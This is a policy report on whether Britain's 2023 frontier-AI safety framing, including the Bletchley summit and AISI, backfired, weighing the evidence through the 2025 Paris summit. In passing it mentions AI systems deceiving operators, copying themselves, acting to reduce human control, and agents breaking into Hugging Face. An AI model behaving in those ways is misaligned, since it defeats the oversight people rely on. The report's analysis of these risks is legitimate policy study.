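# Whether the UK's early frontier-safety framing of AI backfired

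## What did the UK say and do about frontier AI in 2023?

In 2023 the British government, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, made the dangers of the most advanced AI a leading theme of its technology policy. It hired researchers into the civil service to test models from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In November it brought ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. It then turned its team of researchers into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Ministers also talked about growth, health care and bias, but the summit dealt mainly with severe risks from a small class of very capable models. This report calls that way of presenting AI policy "frontier-safety framing". Critics, including some who worry about the same risks, hold that it backfired.

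"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, defined it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The models the term covers change as AI advances, and those that worried ministers in 2023 are nowhere near the frontier now. The scope also varied a little in 2023, because the discussion paper left out narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while the summit's declaration and AISI's remit both included narrow systems with a high potential for harm.

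A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. An *existential risk* is the extreme case, a risk of ending humanity or its prospects. People often treat the two as the same, and much of the dispute over the Bletchley summit depends on which one the British government meant.

### The taskforce and its change of name

The framing took shape over several months. In March 2023 the government proposed five general principles for regulating AI. In April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a taskforce on foundation models (large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many uses), with an initial £100 million. This looked at least partly like industrial policy. Carter wrote in *Chair of UK Gov’s Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* that the money would build "sovereign capabilities" as well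 as guide safety research. The government's press release naming the investor Ian Hogarth as chair, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put more weight on safety. Officials modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit that could move fast on its own authority.

On 7 September the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament in a written statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that the new name acknowledged the unit's work on "systems which could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". Hogarth gave the reasoning more fully in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He argued that a model approaching human skill at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that gets better at biology could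 worsen biological threats. He concluded that a neutral party had to run the tests, because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in public seven weeks later.

The progress report also suggests how little expertise in frontier AI the state had at first. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science and technology department had one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later he counted more than fifty years of experience across the team. Three of the seven members of his advisory board held national-security posts, among them the director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. Two more were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI. Some of the taskforce's outside partners had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to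 do the most good by evidence and reasoning. Another partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, lent its two founders to design tests of AI's social effects.

The government's plans for the summit also focused on risk. It published five objectives in September, and the first three named frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration on its safety, and measures for individual organisations to take. The fourth was joint safety research. Only the fifth, showing how safe development would let people use AI for good, focused on benefits. Ministers told Parliament that the summit would discuss, for example, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity.

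### Sunak's speech and the discussion paper

Sunak set out the case himself at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) began with dangers that don't require a new kind of AI. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. Then he said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely. He read out a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

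He immediately qualified this, telling the audience that people need not lose sleep over it now and that some experts think it will never happen. "I don't want to be alarmist," he added. He argued that even an unlikely outcome deserves a government's attention when the harm would be so great and the developers themselves warn of it.

His proposal was unusual, given the diagnosis. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The state would first learn to test the models. He announced an institute to do this, defended his decision to invite China to the summit, and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Much of the rest was about prosperity, with almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers,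 and £100 million for the use of AI against incurable diseases.

The discussion paper came out the same day. It opened with a note that it was not a statement of government policy. Its eight outside reviewers ranged from Bengio to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and well-known critic of inflated claims about AI. The UK government sorted the risks under three headings. Societal harms covered a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The third heading was loss of control, for which officials described two routes.

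Humans could lose control of AI in two ways. Organisations could gradually hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or works better, until taking control back is no longer practical. An AI system could also act to reduce human control itself, which would require both a disposition to do so and the capability to overcome countermeasures. That disposition might come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. Officials saw early signs of the necessary capabilities in manipulation and cyber offence, but judged that the systems of 2023 fell well short of posing a significant risk. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and noted that some experts thought the whole subject distracted from present harms.

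Part of the paper is hard to reconcile with Sunak's position on regulation. Officials compared AI developers to companies that emit carbon, which spend too little on preventing harm because they do not bear its full cost. They also noted that a firm that adopts strict standards alone may lose ground to its rivals. Economists usually treat these problems as an argument for rules that bind every firm, but the government concluded in 2023 that the subject needed more research.

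### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

The summit met on 1 and 2 November to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with ten companies to work together on testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

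The participating governments agreed their joint text on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) runs to little more than a dozen paragraphs and opens with the opportunities of AI. Next come the risks of systems already in use in housing, employment, health and justice. The countries listed human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, and added: "All of these issues are critically important". Only then did they turn to the frontier, where they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation. The best-known phrase follows:

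> There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm

The rest of that sentence limits the claim to possible harm, deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models rather than from AI in general. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories endorsed the possibility of catastrophe in the broad sense, without estimating how likely it was.

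Still, the two kinds of risk did not get equal treatment. Present harms received an affirmation of their importance, and the signatories welcomed work on them elsewhere. Frontier risks received a programme: governments would build a shared scientific understanding of them and develop "risk-based policies", each according to its own circumstances and laws, and would meet again in 2024. So the complaint that Bletchley ignored bias and privacy is false as a description of the text, while the milder complaint, that it ranked them lower, seems to me<br>

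fair, since the agenda at the end of the declaration deals with frontier risk alone. None of it bound anybody in law. The countries "resolved" and "encouraged", and New Zealand could join a year later simply by saying so.

### What AISI was for

On the second day of the November summit, the taskforce became AISI, a body for safety work alone. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" to Britain and humanity from sudden advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The taskforce, which began in April, had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, but those jobs stayed in the department.

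An *evaluation* here is a systematic test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The institute planned four kinds:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help an attacker as well as a legitimate user, for instance in biology or hacking
- societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, privacy harms and effects on democracy
- the security of the system and the strength of its safeguards
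- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

AISI was "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe, it had no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it depended on companies for access. In her foreword, Donelan quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously, but she also promised to move the debate from speculation towards experiment. The government offered to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued.

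### How the press reported it

Some of the coverage used stronger language than the documents. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) attributed the line about extinction to Sunak himself, and its opening sentences did not indicate that he was quoting other people. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), in the Spectator, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". This wording omits the restriction to the most capable models and turns a potential for catastrophic harm into a danger to the whole species.

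Other outlets emphasised different points. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* led with Sunak's reluctance to regulate. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his remark about not losing sleep, alongside experts' objection that speculative risks were crowding out real ones. A handful of articles cannot establish what the public or foreign officials concluded, but they do show that a reader could come away with a much more apocalyptic message than the declaration contains.

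The government shares responsibility for that with journalists. Sunak chose to read out the extinction statement, and did so approvingly, and his government chose the summit's name and scope. People who later reacted against "Bletchley" may have been reacting to the speech or the headlines without having read the declaration, so an account of the framing's effects has to cover the speech and the headlines as well as the declaration.

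### The five claims, and what came after

The case that the framing backfired consists of five claims:

- Its emphasis on catastrophe provoked the turn away from safety at the Paris summit of 2025.
- It helped to turn US policy against AI safety.
- It tied AI safety to effective altruism, and so to the controversies around that movement.
- It favoured voluntary testing, which companies may refuse, over binding legislation.
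- It sharpened competition between nations over AI.

Any judgement on what the UK said and did in 2023 has to cover events in 2026 as well as 2025, because governments have since returned to frontier risk. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that companies remain free to decline, and that officials will use a classified test of cyber capabilities to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

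Prime minister Andy Burnham went further than Sunak, making loss of control the main item three years after Sunak had treated it as the remote end of a range of risks. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he described AI that could build its own successors without human control as "a dangerous tipping point" and called for an international agreement on safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He drew on a letter from AISI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he reads AISI's statement that AI companies already use AI to build their next models and that how far this will go is "highly uncertain".

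| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration; the UK launches AISI |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea and the UK co-host the second summit; 16 companies make voluntary safety commitments |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | France hosts the AI Action Summit; the US and the UK decline to sign its final statement |
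| February 2025 | AISI's renaming | The UK government renames AISI the AI Security Institute |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | India hosts the AI Impact Summit |
| June 2026 | US order on frontier models | Trump asks companies for up to 30 days' access before release, on a voluntary basis (Davis Wright Tremaine) |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham's statement | Burnham calls for humans to keep control of AI and proposes the Manchester Compact (Prime Minister's Office) |

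## What would count as a backfire, and how could one be shown?

All five claims rest on a sequence of events in which Britain talked about catastrophe in 2023 and something later happened that people worried about catastrophe did not want. The sequence is mostly real, but people who argue about Bletchley often skip the question of whether the talk caused the later events.

*Backlash* means organised or official opposition to an idea or policy, whatever its cause. US vice-president JD Vance's dismissal of AI safety worries in Paris in February 2025 would count as backlash even if the Bletchley summit had not influenced it. A *partial backfire* is a harm to the framing's own aims that would have been smaller or absent without the framing. A *net backfire* occurs when such harms outweigh the framing's benefits.

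A policy backfires when it sets back its own aims, and the British government's aim was to reduce severe risks from frontier AI. If the summit drew officials away from work on biased hiring software, that was a real harm and critics can fairly complain about it, but it set back somebody else's aims. It would become a backfire if it then set back the government's aim too, for instance because campaigners against bias refused to support laws on frontier models.

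Showing that opposition followed the framing is enough to establish a backlash, but not a partial backfire, because the opposition might have come anyway and some of it already existed. Before the summit, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) replied to it. A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who compared claims of existential risk to a religion. Three years later, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) made much the same complaint. Bletchley may have intensified the complaint, but showing that would require knowing how strong it was before.

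Proving that the framing did some harm would not prove that it backfired on net. If it lost AISI a year of cooperation with one foreign government but gave it access to the AI companies two years sooner than it would otherwise have had, the framing would have partly backfired but quite possibly done more good than harm.

### Compared with what?

To claim that the framing caused harm is to compare the real world with one in which Britain did something else. Critics of Bletchley rarely specify this *counterfactual*. At least three are plausible, and they lead to different conclusions.

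If Britain had held no summit, the world of late 2023 would still have had ChatGPT, the extinction statement and Sunak's taskforce, but not the series of summits that began at Bletchley. Paris was the third in that series, so a turn away from safety there depended on Bletchley almost by definition. But the harm is slight by this comparison, because France might have held an AI summit of its own, with no earlier international agreement on frontier risk to retreat from.

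One could also imagine the same summit with a wider agenda, in which jobs, bias and privacy got programmes of work alongside biological weapons and loss of control. Most critics seem to have this comparison in mind, and it is the fairest test of the framing itself because it holds the event constant. Fewer people would probably have believed the charge that AI safety was a hobby of effective altruists. It is much less clear that the US government would have been friendlier in 2025, because a government that dislikes regulation may well object more to a summit about bias and labour markets than to one about bioweapons.

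The last alternative is a summit that ministers presented as a matter of national security from the start, with cyberattacks and biological weapons on the agenda and no talk of extinction. The British government moved in this direction when it renamed AISI in 2025. If it had done so in 2023, newspapers would have had little basis for the "Dr Doom" headlines. But rivalry between nations might well have been worse, since states tend to treat security as a competition, and Sunak already had to defend his invitation to China. The actual policy also had some of this emphasis already, since the taskforce's board included security officials and Sunak's speech mentioned weapons and crime near the start. It would be surprising if such a small change in framing had led to very different results.

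The final weighing must also use the same counterfactual for the framing's benefits and its harms. Someone who credits the framing with AISI by imagining no summit, and then blames it for Paris by imagining a broader summit, has compared the real world with two different alternatives, so the two results can't be added together to give a net effect.

### Looking for traces

Nobody can rerun 2023 to test the framing's effect. Political scientists who study single events often use *process tracing*, which means working out what traces a cause should have left if it operated, then looking for them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines the method as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence in the light of particular hypotheses. Roughly, evidence is diagnostic when it is more likely under one explanation than under the others.

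Showing a backfire starts with description. Collier's example is a study by Nina Tannenwald, who argued that horror at the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 grew into a taboo that restrained later American governments. Before she could test that, she had to show that the horror occurred, how far it spread, and that it amounted to a taboo. In the case of Bletchley, a critic who says that apocalyptic talk repelled officials abroad must first show that they heard it as apocalyptic, which is not obvious, given how far some headlines strayed from the declaration.

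Of the four kinds of evidence that seem most useful here, timing is the easiest to check. A policy that a government had settled on by the summer of 2023 can't be a reaction to the summit. Collier calls this kind of check a *hoop test*, which can eliminate a hypothesis but can't confirm one.

Politicians' stated reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because politicians choose reasons to suit an audience. A speaker who already opposes regulation may cite Bletchley because the audience has heard of it. In Collier's scheme, a stated reason is a *straw in the wind*, which shifts the odds slightly. Internal documents are much stronger evidence, because officials writing for colleagues have less reason to tailor their explanations. A memo that gives the summit as the reason for a decision would be a *smoking gun*. Finding one would go a long way towards confirming the claim, while failing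 to find one would weaken it only modestly. Collier's fourth category, the *doubly decisive* test, confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest, but evidence that strong is rare in politics.

Comparing countries could also help show whether the framing backfired. All the governments at Bletchley agreed the same declaration, so if the framing by itself turned governments against AI safety, this should have happened in many of them. If it happened mainly where power changed hands, the change of government is the more likely cause. The United States fits the second pattern, since one administration joined the declaration in 2023 and its successor refused to sign in Paris. But Britain also refused to sign in Paris after a change of government, and it is very unlikely to have been reacting against its own summit in the way critics say the Americans were. The two governments may have refused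 for different reasons.

Rival explanations are sometimes mutually exclusive, but they can also both be true, a point Collier accepted from the political scientist Sherry Zaks in a 2019 addendum to his article. A new president and an irritating summit could both have pushed American policy in the same direction. Good evidence that the president influenced policy is then not necessarily evidence that the summit didn't, though it may mean the summit explains less of the change.

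### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much a piece of evidence ought to move anyone. Every number here is illustrative. Take the claim that the framing materially caused some outcome, meaning that the outcome would not have happened, or would have been clearly smaller, without it. Call the claim $C$ and the evidence $E$. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{P(C)\,P(E \mid C)}{P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

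Suppose the probability that the framing backfired is initially 30%, and a foreign politician then gives a hostile speech that mentions Bletchley. Such a speech was quite likely if the framing backfired, say 80%, but also fairly likely if it didn't, say 60%, because opponents of AI safety need something to criticise. The speech therefore raises the probability of a backfire to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 36%.

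Now suppose that a planning paper turns up instead, in which officials name Bletchley as the reason for the decision. The chance that such a paper was written and became public is perhaps 0.3 if the claim is true and, say, 0.05 if it is false. Finding the paper would therefore raise the probability of the claim from 30% to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.035), or 72%.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | From 30%, if it turns up | From 30%, if it does not |
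|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile speech that mentions Bletchley | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36% | 18% |
| Planning paper that names Bletchley as the reason | 0.3 | 0.05 | 72% | 24% |

The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.33 for the speech and 6 for the paper. The paper is therefore much stronger evidence, even though it is less likely to exist in either case.

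Three independent speeches would raise the estimate from 30% to about 50%, but politicians borrow lines from each other, and a speech that only repeats an earlier one adds almost nothing. The last column assumes that somebody has looked where the paper would be. While a government's files stay closed, not finding the paper is almost equally likely under either hypothesis, so the estimate should stay near 30%.

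The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting estimate. A sceptic who starts at 10% reaches only 40% after reading the same planning paper. People can therefore agree about every document and still disagree about whether Bletchley backfired, at least until the evidence is much stronger than a few speeches.

### Do warnings of catastrophe put people off?

Critics say that talk of catastrophe either repels people or crowds out their concern for harms AI already causes. Experiments can test this part of their case, and researchers have studied crowding out more than repulsion.

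*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Treatment groups read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, and in the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

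The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, though the evidence from a ten-point scale in the third study was weaker. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause *immediate* harm, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, whereas crowding out would have lowered them. The 0.12-point effect is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

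In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a change of +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 69 registered hypotheses across the three studies, one chance result this close to the threshold is unsurprising. But the second study was the only one with British participants, so it is worth repeating in Britain.

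Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Their title makes a stronger claim, and some readers went further than the title. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, for example, cites the paper as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured what people think minutes after reading five headlines. By 2024 the participants had also lived through a year of stories about AI and human extinction, so the results show the effect of slightly more such coverage and not of the first wave.

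*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps, one of which is that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment. No survey would reveal the weakness in this step, which is that there is a simpler possible explanation. ChatGPT may have brought in the money, and faster development may then have made more people worry about existential risk. If so, the talk and the investment rose together without the talk causing the investment. Much of what people blame on Bletchley could likewise have had other causes.

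Repulsion is a stronger claim, because it means that a warning left people *less* concerned, or less willing to support action, than no warning would have. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had held weapons of mass destruction made some conservatives believe it more firmly, which became known as the "backfire effect". Later work mostly failed to find it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and none reliably produced the effect. This research doesn't settle the matter for AI, because it tested factual corrections rather than warnings about the future, but it is a reason to be sceptical at first of any claim that a message achieved the reverse of its purpose.

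### Failing to mobilise is not the same as repelling

At first sight, more recent studies look worse for warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

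However, some message always comes last in a forced ranking. The method compares messages with each other, and every group saw a message. A message about existential risk could therefore come last and still move people, just less than one about their children would. Trippenbach and colleagues propose several reasons why messages about existential risk might put people off, chiefly that reminders of death make people defensive, but these come from general psychology and were not tested by the ranking.

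British evidence points the same way. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. According to Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the tests were meant to help campaigners turn passive concern into action. The score of 14 means that extinction was a poor recruiting message, not that 14% of people cared or that the rest were put off.

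The same post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of five countries in which concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, cite its 2025 survey, among others, as evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60%. Differences in the questions may explain the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither figure can show that warnings caused public fatigue.

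Other studies are also consistent with weak mobilisation and little repulsion. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* concerns the sentence that Sunak read out at the Royal Society. In earlier polling, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other priorities matter more, with climate change a frequent example. Ranking the risk below others is a much milder reaction than being repelled by it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a far more sympathetic group, 89 people who went to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI was 70%, but people who choose to attend such an event are not much of a guide to what others think.

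The order of the message may also matter. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the US research firm Engagious, reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026. The case for safeguards that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and Sunak had no such real incident to draw on. Still, the Bletchley Declaration follows a roughly similar order, though the public was more likely to see the headlines.

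### Why governments may react differently

Even perfect evidence about the public would not settle most of the five claims, because the public was hardly involved. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low, even around the Bletchley summit. They also point to research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. If that is right, the reactions that mattered between 2023 and 2025 were those of ministers, advisers, company executives and lobbyists, and no randomised experiment has tested how summits affected them.

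Crowding out also works differently in a government. A person can easily worry about bioweapons and biased software at once, but a summit has only two days and a department has a limited budget. So the distraction claim could be false of survey participants and true of civil servants. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether it is true of civil servants, and checking would mean comparing agendas, staff numbers and spending before and after 2023.

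Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed ways in which discussion of existential risk from AI could go wrong. Too many alarms that turned out to be unreasonable could produce a "cry wolf" effect, and associations with science fiction could stop people taking the subject seriously. The topic could also become politicised, as climate change had, with beliefs about the risk tied to party or ideology. They added that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, so fear of backlash can distort the science as well.

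This was three years before Bletchley, so the worry is not hindsight. It can also be tested. If the framing politicised AI risk, views should have split along party lines after 2023, and more sharply where people had heard more of the framing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by an advocacy group, found negligible partisan differences among American voters. But politicians can divide over a question on which their voters agree, so the prediction needs to be tested separately on them.

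The limited evidence on elites shows them reacting to the same message in opposite ways. When a former Anthropic researcher warned of extinction in September 2026, AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described alarm slowly growing in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening senators for a briefing. In Britain, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the campaign group ControlAI's team of three won the support of more than a hundred parliamentarians using the catastrophe message, which was the public's least favourite.

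The Pentagon and Sanders responded differently to the same warning, probably more because of what each already wanted from AI than because of the warning's wording. The same may be true of the governments that drew very different lessons from Bletchley.

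## Did the Bletchley framing provoke the turn at the 2025 Paris summit?

France hosted the third summit in the series, which it named the AI Action Summit, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Safety was part of one of the summit's five themes, whereas four of Bletchley's five objectives had concerned risk and safety research. If Britain's warnings provoked this change, Paris is the clearest case of the framing damaging its own cause. There is evidence of a French reaction against Bletchley, some of it in the planners' own words. But French officials also had strong reasons to want a different kind of summit whatever Britain had said, and those reasons probably explain more of what happened.

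### What changed between Bletchley and Paris

British organisers had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, which made agreement harder but suited a host looking for investors. The Paris programme put safety under trust in AI, one of five tracks listed in Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025). The others were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

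The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts, came out shortly before the summit, and the UK government had presented it as evidence for decision-makers to use there. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers gave the report a back room. Companies had also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. Many did, but Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme had no place for following this up. The companies used the stage to show products instead, and other organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

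About 60 countries and organisations signed the final statement, "on inclusive and sustainable artificial intelligence for people and the planet". They agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI, to do more about AI's environmental impact, and to set up observatories to study its effect on jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh found only a passing reference to Bletchley's aims, and in *The Paris Summit*, Torchio (2025) found no substantial commitment on safety.

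The summit's focus shifted from future harms more to AI's opportunities than to its present harms. Milmo (2025) reported in *‘Engine of inequality’: delegates discuss AI’s global impact at Paris summit* that inequality and AI's environmental impact featured in the opening exchanges, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thought discussion of current harms was notably muted too. Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described a consistent message that opportunities now far outweighed threats. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told delegates that the biggest risk could be missing out.

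### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

CSIS reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These came from the broader agenda that France had adopted and had little to do with Bletchley. That agenda was close to what Bletchley's critics had asked for in 2023, so the American refusal to sign adds to the doubt that a broader summit that year would have kept a later American government's support.

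On the first day of the summit, *The Times* reported that the United States had also insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. In his blog post *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz therefore blamed the Americans as well as the French for what the statement left out, arguing that the Americans had demanded the omission and then refused to sign anyway because of the language about diversity.

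It is hard to tell how much the American demand changed the text. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the final version was identical to the draft the newsletter had leaked the week before. It also still mentioned the environment, including in its title. If the report in *The Times* was right, the French refused at least one American condition and met the one about existential risk, a subject they had shown no wish to include. Only a draft earlier than the leaked one would show whether the Americans got anything removed.

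Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign was almost the opposite. A spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". If that was the real reason, the British government thought Paris had moved too far from Bletchley. Campos and Touzet read the refusal as a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, instead attributed it to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Days later, ministers replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name, which fits either reading. Under both readings, the British refusal is not evidence that the Bletchley framing backfired.

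### Was the change a loss?

Some people who take AI's dangers seriously welcomed the turn at Paris, including Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed by fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. He said they adopted the phrase "AI safety" because it was broad enough to cover hacking and bioweapons while also placating people who feared extinction. He thought this hurt the testing institutes, which worked on real dangers but looked to many as if they were preoccupied with existential risk. MacCarthy wanted the tests to continue under any name, and he wanted Washington and London to sign the Paris statement so that existential risk would stay on the margins.

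This is a good argument for a partial backfire, since it comes from someone who wants the institutes to succeed. But the Paris organisers did not make the distinction that MacCarthy welcomed. They left out the company frameworks, which deal largely with weapons and cyberattacks. The Amazon and Microsoft frameworks that Mowshowitz reviewed both treat chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and hacking as main categories. A government that objected only to talk of extinction would have had no reason to drop the frameworks.

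Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the statement for a different reason. It reflected many countries' shared concerns about human rights, inclusion, sustainability and, above all, work. They believe an AI policy that serves workers has to stop grouping every issue under safety. They still called the summit a missed opportunity because the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach.

The best argument on the other side is that Bletchley's narrow agenda complemented work under way elsewhere. As Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out, the UN, the OECD, the G20 and others were already dealing with AI's wider social effects. By broadening the agenda, France added another forum on those effects and removed the only one devoted to frontier risk. Transformer stressed the collective-action problem. Each country gains by promoting its own industry, so only an agreement can restrain them all, and the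 summit had used a rare chance to negotiate one to advertise French start-ups. Mowshowitz argued that voluntary commitments can work for a while if the companies are few and willing and governments can monitor them and intervene if necessary, but he thought governments were giving up on monitoring.

These critics are right that Paris was a setback for the aims of the British framing. The scientific report and the company frameworks still existed, but heads of government mostly passed up a good opportunity to discuss them. Whether Bletchley caused the setback is a separate question, and the French planning documents are more useful than the reactions for answering it.

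### What French planners said about Bletchley

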